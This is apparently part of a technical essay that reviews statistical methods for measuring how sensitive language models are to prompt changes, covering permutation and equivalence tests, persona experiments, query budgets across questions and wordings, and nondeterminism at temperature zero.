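### Comparing two sets of texts

Many outputs, such as medical advice, are neither simply right nor wrong. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method for these that they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It needs only black-box access and works as follows:

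1. Sample $k$ outputs for the original prompt and $k$ for the changed one.
2. Turn each output into an embedding and compute the cosine similarity of pairs, which is high when two texts have similar meanings. The similarities between outputs for the original prompt form the set $P_0$. Those between an original output and a changed one form $P_1$.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are. This is the effect size.
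4. Pool the $2k$ outputs, split them at random into two new groups of $k$, and recompute the effect size. Repeat this $B$ times.

The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_0\,\|\,P_1)=\tfrac12D(P_0\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12D(P_1\,\|\,M),$$

where $M$ is the average of the two distributions and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only when the distributions are identical.

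The fourth step is a permutation test. If changing the prompt has no effect, it doesn't matter which outputs are labeled "original", so the real split should look like a typical random one. If $c$ of the $B$ random splits give an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$. The test shuffles outputs instead of similarities because similarities that share an output are not independent. Shuffling requires no new queries.

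Testing many changes produces false alarms. With eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34 per cent if no change has any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.625 per cent here. With $B$ random splits, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(1+B)$, so reaching this stricter level takes at least 159 splits.

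The comparison can miss a real change because it leaves out similarities among the changed outputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, and after a change to the prompt it always answers "yes". Two answers to the original prompt agree half the time, and so do an original answer and a changed one. $P_0$ and $P_1$ therefore look alike, and the test will usually miss the change however many samples one draws.

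### Personas in a medical prompt

Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question by adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical personas to leave the answers much the same and four others to change them. The table gives the effect sizes for three of the nine models, with p-values where the result was significant.

| Persona | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
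|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Comedian | 0.32 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 | 0.36 (p < 0.001) |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 (p < 0.05) | 0.31 (p < 0.01) |
| Reviewer for NeurIPS, an AI conference | 0.28 (p < 0.01) | 0.28 (p < 0.05) | 0.30 (p < 0.01) |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.19 |

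No medical persona had a significant effect on the two larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Rauba and colleagues say that most of the other personas did, but only two of the four had a significant effect on GPT-4. They also say that smaller models don't show this pattern and are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B, which they count as small, fits the pattern better than GPT-4 does. Two other small models, Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt, had no significant results, which could mean that they ignore personas or that their answers vary too much for the test to detect an effect.

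The effect sizes are well above zero even where no effect is significant. A divergence can't be negative, so chance differences between finite samples always push it up. The same happens with simpler measures. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, two batches of 20 runs of the same prompt will differ in accuracy by about 10 points on average. An effect of 0.22 is therefore hard to interpret without the average effect in the random splits, which would show how much of it chance explains.

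### Changes that should and should not matter

A second experiment bears more closely on the distinction between model sensitivity and task sensitivity. The prompts describe a patient, such as a 70-year-old smoker called John, and ask for recommendations under British guidelines on cardiovascular disease. Control changes, such as a new name, should not affect the advice, while target changes, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group, should. Rauba and colleagues measure the test's false positive rate as the share of control changes it detects, and its true positive rate as the share of target changes it detects.

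Raising the significance level increases the share of both target and control changes that register. The best model therefore depends on how many control changes are allowed to register. Phi-3 detects the most target changes if the limit is 1 per cent of control changes, and Mistral 7B detects the most if it is 5 per cent.

This is more informative than a single sensitivity figure, because a model that always gives the same advice no longer looks good. However, a test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, so even a model that ignores the patient's name completely will have a false positive rate of about 5 per cent. Only a rate above the chosen level counts against the model. The sample outputs also mention John by name, so renaming the patient changes the text, and perhaps its embedding, even if the medical advice is identical. Replacing names with a placeholder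 before computing similarities would avoid this. The test can detect that the advice changed, but not whether it changed in the right direction.

### Dependence on the embedding and the distance

Rauba and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with other embedding models and found that whether the medical personas had a significant effect depended on the embedding. With OpenAI's Ada embeddings, three of the eight personas were significant, and the figures match those for GPT-3.5 above. With each of three alternatives, Jasper, Stella and Kalm, all eight were significant, including the four medical ones. The ranking still makes sense broadly, since the effect with Jasper was only 0.07 for "doctor", against 0.48 for "child".

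The distance measure matters as much. In another repeat, two personas were significant under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, three under Euclidean and Wasserstein distance, and all eight under three versions of energy distance. These figures contradict the paper's summary, which describes the decisions as consistent across measures.

The effect of "Act as a doctor" that the more sensitive versions detect is probably real. Almost any edit to a prompt shifts the model's token probabilities at least slightly, so the two output distributions are almost never exactly equal. Whether a test detects the difference depends on the size of the shift, the number of samples and how well the measure picks up that kind of shift.

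### Why a non-significant result does not show robustness

Suppose rewording a question lowers a model's accuracy on it from 80 to 60 per cent. A standard test with 20 runs of each wording would find no significant difference about 70 per cent of the time. If that result counted as evidence of robustness, a model would be more likely to pass with fewer runs, and almost every model would pass with two runs per wording. Rauba and colleagues warn that failing to reject equality does not imply that the distributions are identical. When they lengthened the persona prompts, none of the eight personas had a statistically significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens. The persona may matter less in a long prompt, or its effect may be harder to detect there.

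An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as some margin $\Delta$, and tries to reject that:

$$H_0:\ |p-q|\ge\Delta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ |p-q|<\Delta.$$

Regulators use equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug works like the original. The tester computes a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and declares equivalence at the 5 per cent level if the whole interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. If the model gets 16 of 20 runs right with each wording, the interval runs from about −21 to 21 percentage points, so we can't rule out even a 20-point fall.

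Strong evidence of robustness requires many runs. If a model's accuracy is 80 per cent under both wordings, an equivalence test needs about 270 runs per wording to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the two accuracies are within 10 points of each other, and about 1,100 to show that they are within 5. With too few runs, an equivalence test fails to show robustness, which is better in a safety check than failing to show sensitivity, as an ordinary test would.

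For free text, the margin is hard to choose because nobody knows how much a divergence of 0.1 matters to a patient. It is more practical to reduce each output to a decision, such as whether it recommends statins, and set a margin for how often that decision may change. The permutation test also doesn't work for testing equivalence, because shuffling is valid only if the two distributions are equal, and the null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that they differ.

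### Testing single words when outputs are random

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (December 2025), Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar applied the same idea to each word of a prompt. They had GPT-4 suggest synonyms for a word, substituted each synonym in turn, sampled outputs for the original and changed prompts, and compared the two sets. Unlike SMAB, the method accounts for random variation in the output.

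The new method uses energy distance in place of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$E=2A-B-C.$$

Here $A$ is the average distance between an original output and a changed one, $B$ the average distance among the original outputs, and $C$ the average among the changed outputs. Including $C$ removes the blind spot described above. When answers are either right or wrong, and the distance between a right and a wrong answer is 1, $E$ equals $2(p-q)^2$, twice the corrected disagreement between two wordings.

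The estimate of $E$ is above zero even when a word has no effect, because the averages $B$ and $C$ include each output's zero distance to itself, which makes them too small. With 40 outputs per prompt, the default in the published code, $E$ for such a word averages one twentieth of the typical distance between two outputs. The permutation test accounts for this bias, but a coloured map of effect sizes does not.

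The method averages the p-values of a word's synonyms to get a single p-value for the word, which makes real effects hard to detect. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and four others have 0.5, the average is 0.4, whereas a Bonferroni correction for five tests would give 0.005, which is significant. If none of the five synonyms has an effect and the tests are independent, the average falls below 0.05 less than once in 100,000 cases, so the method is far stricter than its nominal 5 per cent level.

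In the paper's clinical example, one word in a description of symptoms had altered a model's advice at a hospital. None of the five most influential words in the test prompt had a statistically significant effect, and the paper concludes that the analysis confirms the model's stability. But a non-significant result cannot confirm stability, and averaging the p-values weakens the evidence further.

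Different models also ranked the words very differently. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair of the seven models was 0.44. The models may depend on different words, or the rankings may be mostly noise. Ranking the words twice with the same model and correlating the results would help show which. Rauba and colleagues did find that the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stabilized as they drew more samples.

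For a prompt with 60 different words, five synonyms per word and 40 outputs per synonym, the method needs 12,000 outputs for the changed prompts alone.

### Dividing a budget of queries

A fixed number of queries can go to more questions, more wordings or more repeats. Suppose a test has $N$ questions, draws $K$ new wordings for each and runs every wording $m$ times. The variance of the average accuracy is then

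$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{NK}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{NKm},$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance between questions, $\sigma_W^2$ the variance between wordings of a question and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between repeats. More questions shrink all three terms, while more repeats shrink only the last. If average accuracy is all one wants, the best plan is to ask as many questions as possible once each, in a randomly chosen wording.

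A common rule for sample size assumes that each sample is a different question. Using this rule, *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) calculates that about 246 samples are enough to measure an accuracy of 80 per cent to within 5 points. If half of the variance comes from differences between questions, asking 25 questions ten times each gives a margin of error of about 12 points from nearly the same number of queries.

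Measuring sensitivity requires repeated answers, but two per wording are enough if there are many questions. An evaluator can ask each question twice in each of two wordings and score every answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Subtracting the first score in wording two from the first score in wording one gives one difference, and the second scores give another. The expected product of the two differences is exactly $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of a right answer in each wording, because the differences are independent. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time regardless of wording, the product has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.32. With 1,000 questions, or 4,000 queries, the standard error of the average product is 0.01. If that average is zero, the 95 per cent upper limit on the average of $(p-q)^2$ is about 0.017, which corresponds to a typical difference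 of 13 percentage points between wordings.

A single important prompt needs more repeats per wording. The best number is roughly $\sigma_R^2/\sigma_W^2$, with a minimum of two. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends 4, 8 or 16 samples per example. Repeats are most useful where the model is unsure, since $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) likewise notes that scoring a single sample on such questions amounts to a coin flip.

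| Aim | Questions | Wordings | Runs per wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | As many as possible | One per question, at random | 1 |
| Average sensitivity to wording | Hundreds or more | 2 or more per question | 2 |
| Robustness of one prompt | 1 | Several | Hundreds, for a narrow margin |
| Spread of scores across templates | Many | Dozens of shared templates | 1, or 2 to measure noise |

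### How many wordings are enough

The last row of the table differs from the others because many benchmarks use the same templates for every question. A bad template then lowers the score on many questions at once, and adding questions does not average this out. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing the number of templates. It defines an evaluation as reliable if, with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the mean and variance of the scores are within 0.01 of their values over all meaning-preserving prompts. The method runs a reference model on 100 random variants, treats the result as the truth, and finds the smallest number of variants whose scores nearly always come close to it.

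By the usual normal approximation, the number of variants needed to estimate the mean score to within 0.01 is about 27,000 times the variance of the scores. On GPQA, the variances that Lior and colleagues report imply about 8 variants for Grok-3, 27 for Llama 3.3 70B and 138 for DeepSeek-V3. They used Llama as the reference for all five of their models, which would give DeepSeek-V3 far too few variants. Their method could not give an answer above 100 in any case, because it treats the result from 100 reference variants as the truth, and a sample of all 100 matches that result exactly.

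The margin of 0.01 is also too wide to show whether the estimate of the variance, the part that describes sensitivity, is reliable. The largest variance in the paper's main results is 0.0051, so an estimate of zero would count as reliable for every model.

Some of the reported variance may come from chance rather than wording. Lior and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, which leaves its sampling fully random, and the other models at 0 to 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 198 GPQA questions had a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.0009. Random sampling could contribute up to $0.41\times0.59/198=0.0012$ if every question were equally uncertain. The true contribution must be smaller, but how much smaller is unknown without repeated runs of the same prompts. Llama, at temperature zero, had a variance of 0.0010, so wording can produce variation of this size with little contribution from chance.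 On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each variant also used a new random selection of 1,000 questions. That alone would give a variance of nearly 0.0002, roughly the entire amount reported for three of the five models.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost by not asking every question with every template. Their method, PromptEval, tests a small, balanced selection of pairs and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, the chance that template $i$ gives a right answer to question $j$ is

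$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how good the template is and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. On MMLU, the method estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates for about the cost of running two templates in full. It could often estimate the median from 200 answers, but the best and worst templates took more. That is a drawback for anyone interested in robustness, which depends on the worst ones.

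The formula also assumes that a better template improves the odds on every question by the same factor. Sadrieh found that about half of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, which suggests that this assumption is often wrong. PromptEval is therefore better suited to estimating how template scores are spread than to finding which answers a rewording flips.

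Randomness affects measures based on the worst or best wording more as the number of wordings grows. *Same Question, Different Answers* recommends reporting "reliable capability" and "latent capability" alongside the average accuracy over paraphrases. If these mean being right under every wording and under at least one, a model with the same 80 per cent chance of a right answer under every wording would have a reliable capability of 33 per cent with five wordings and 11 per cent with ten. Its latent capability would be almost 100 per cent in both cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the number of distinct answers rises as one adds up to five paraphrases. Repeating the original question five times would produce some of this rise in any model that samples its answers.

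### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero often does not remove the randomness from a model's output, even though the model then chooses the most probable token at every step. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order varies mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can determine the order of the additions, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The computation is repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their requests join. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and finishes them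 in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that investigated the problem, repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical results.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, found that moving a text from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed a small Qwen model's most probable token at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19 per cent. All 62 were near-ties between the top two tokens. Rerunning the texts in a batch of one changed nothing. At a rate of 0.19 per cent, an answer of 300 tokens has about a 43 per cent chance of at least one change, if positions are independent, and every later token can then differ as well. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially affected, because a small early difference can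 lead to a different chain of thought.

Outputs can also vary even without batching, when a server reuses stored computations from an earlier prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied these differences by sending requests one at a time. In the test that produced 80 different texts, software that gives the same result for every batch size reduced them to one, but raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this kind of slowdown may be why deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification.

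Repeated runs at temperature zero can make a model's output look more stable than it is. Repeats on a lightly loaded server may all agree, even when the same prompt would give other answers under heavier load. If all the original prompts run in the morning and all the paraphrases in the evening, the effect of a difference in load could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Running the originals and paraphrases together in random order prevents this.

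Measuring at temperature zero can misrepresent sensitivity even if the output is perfectly deterministic. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers, and a paraphrase lowers the probability of the first from 51 to 49 per cent. At temperature zero the answer flips every time, although the probabilities have hardly changed. If another paraphrase lowers the probability from 95 to 55 per cent, the answer stays the same and the test records no sensitivity. Repeated runs at a temperature of 1 would show that the second change is much larger. What matters to users is the sensitivity at the temperature they will use.
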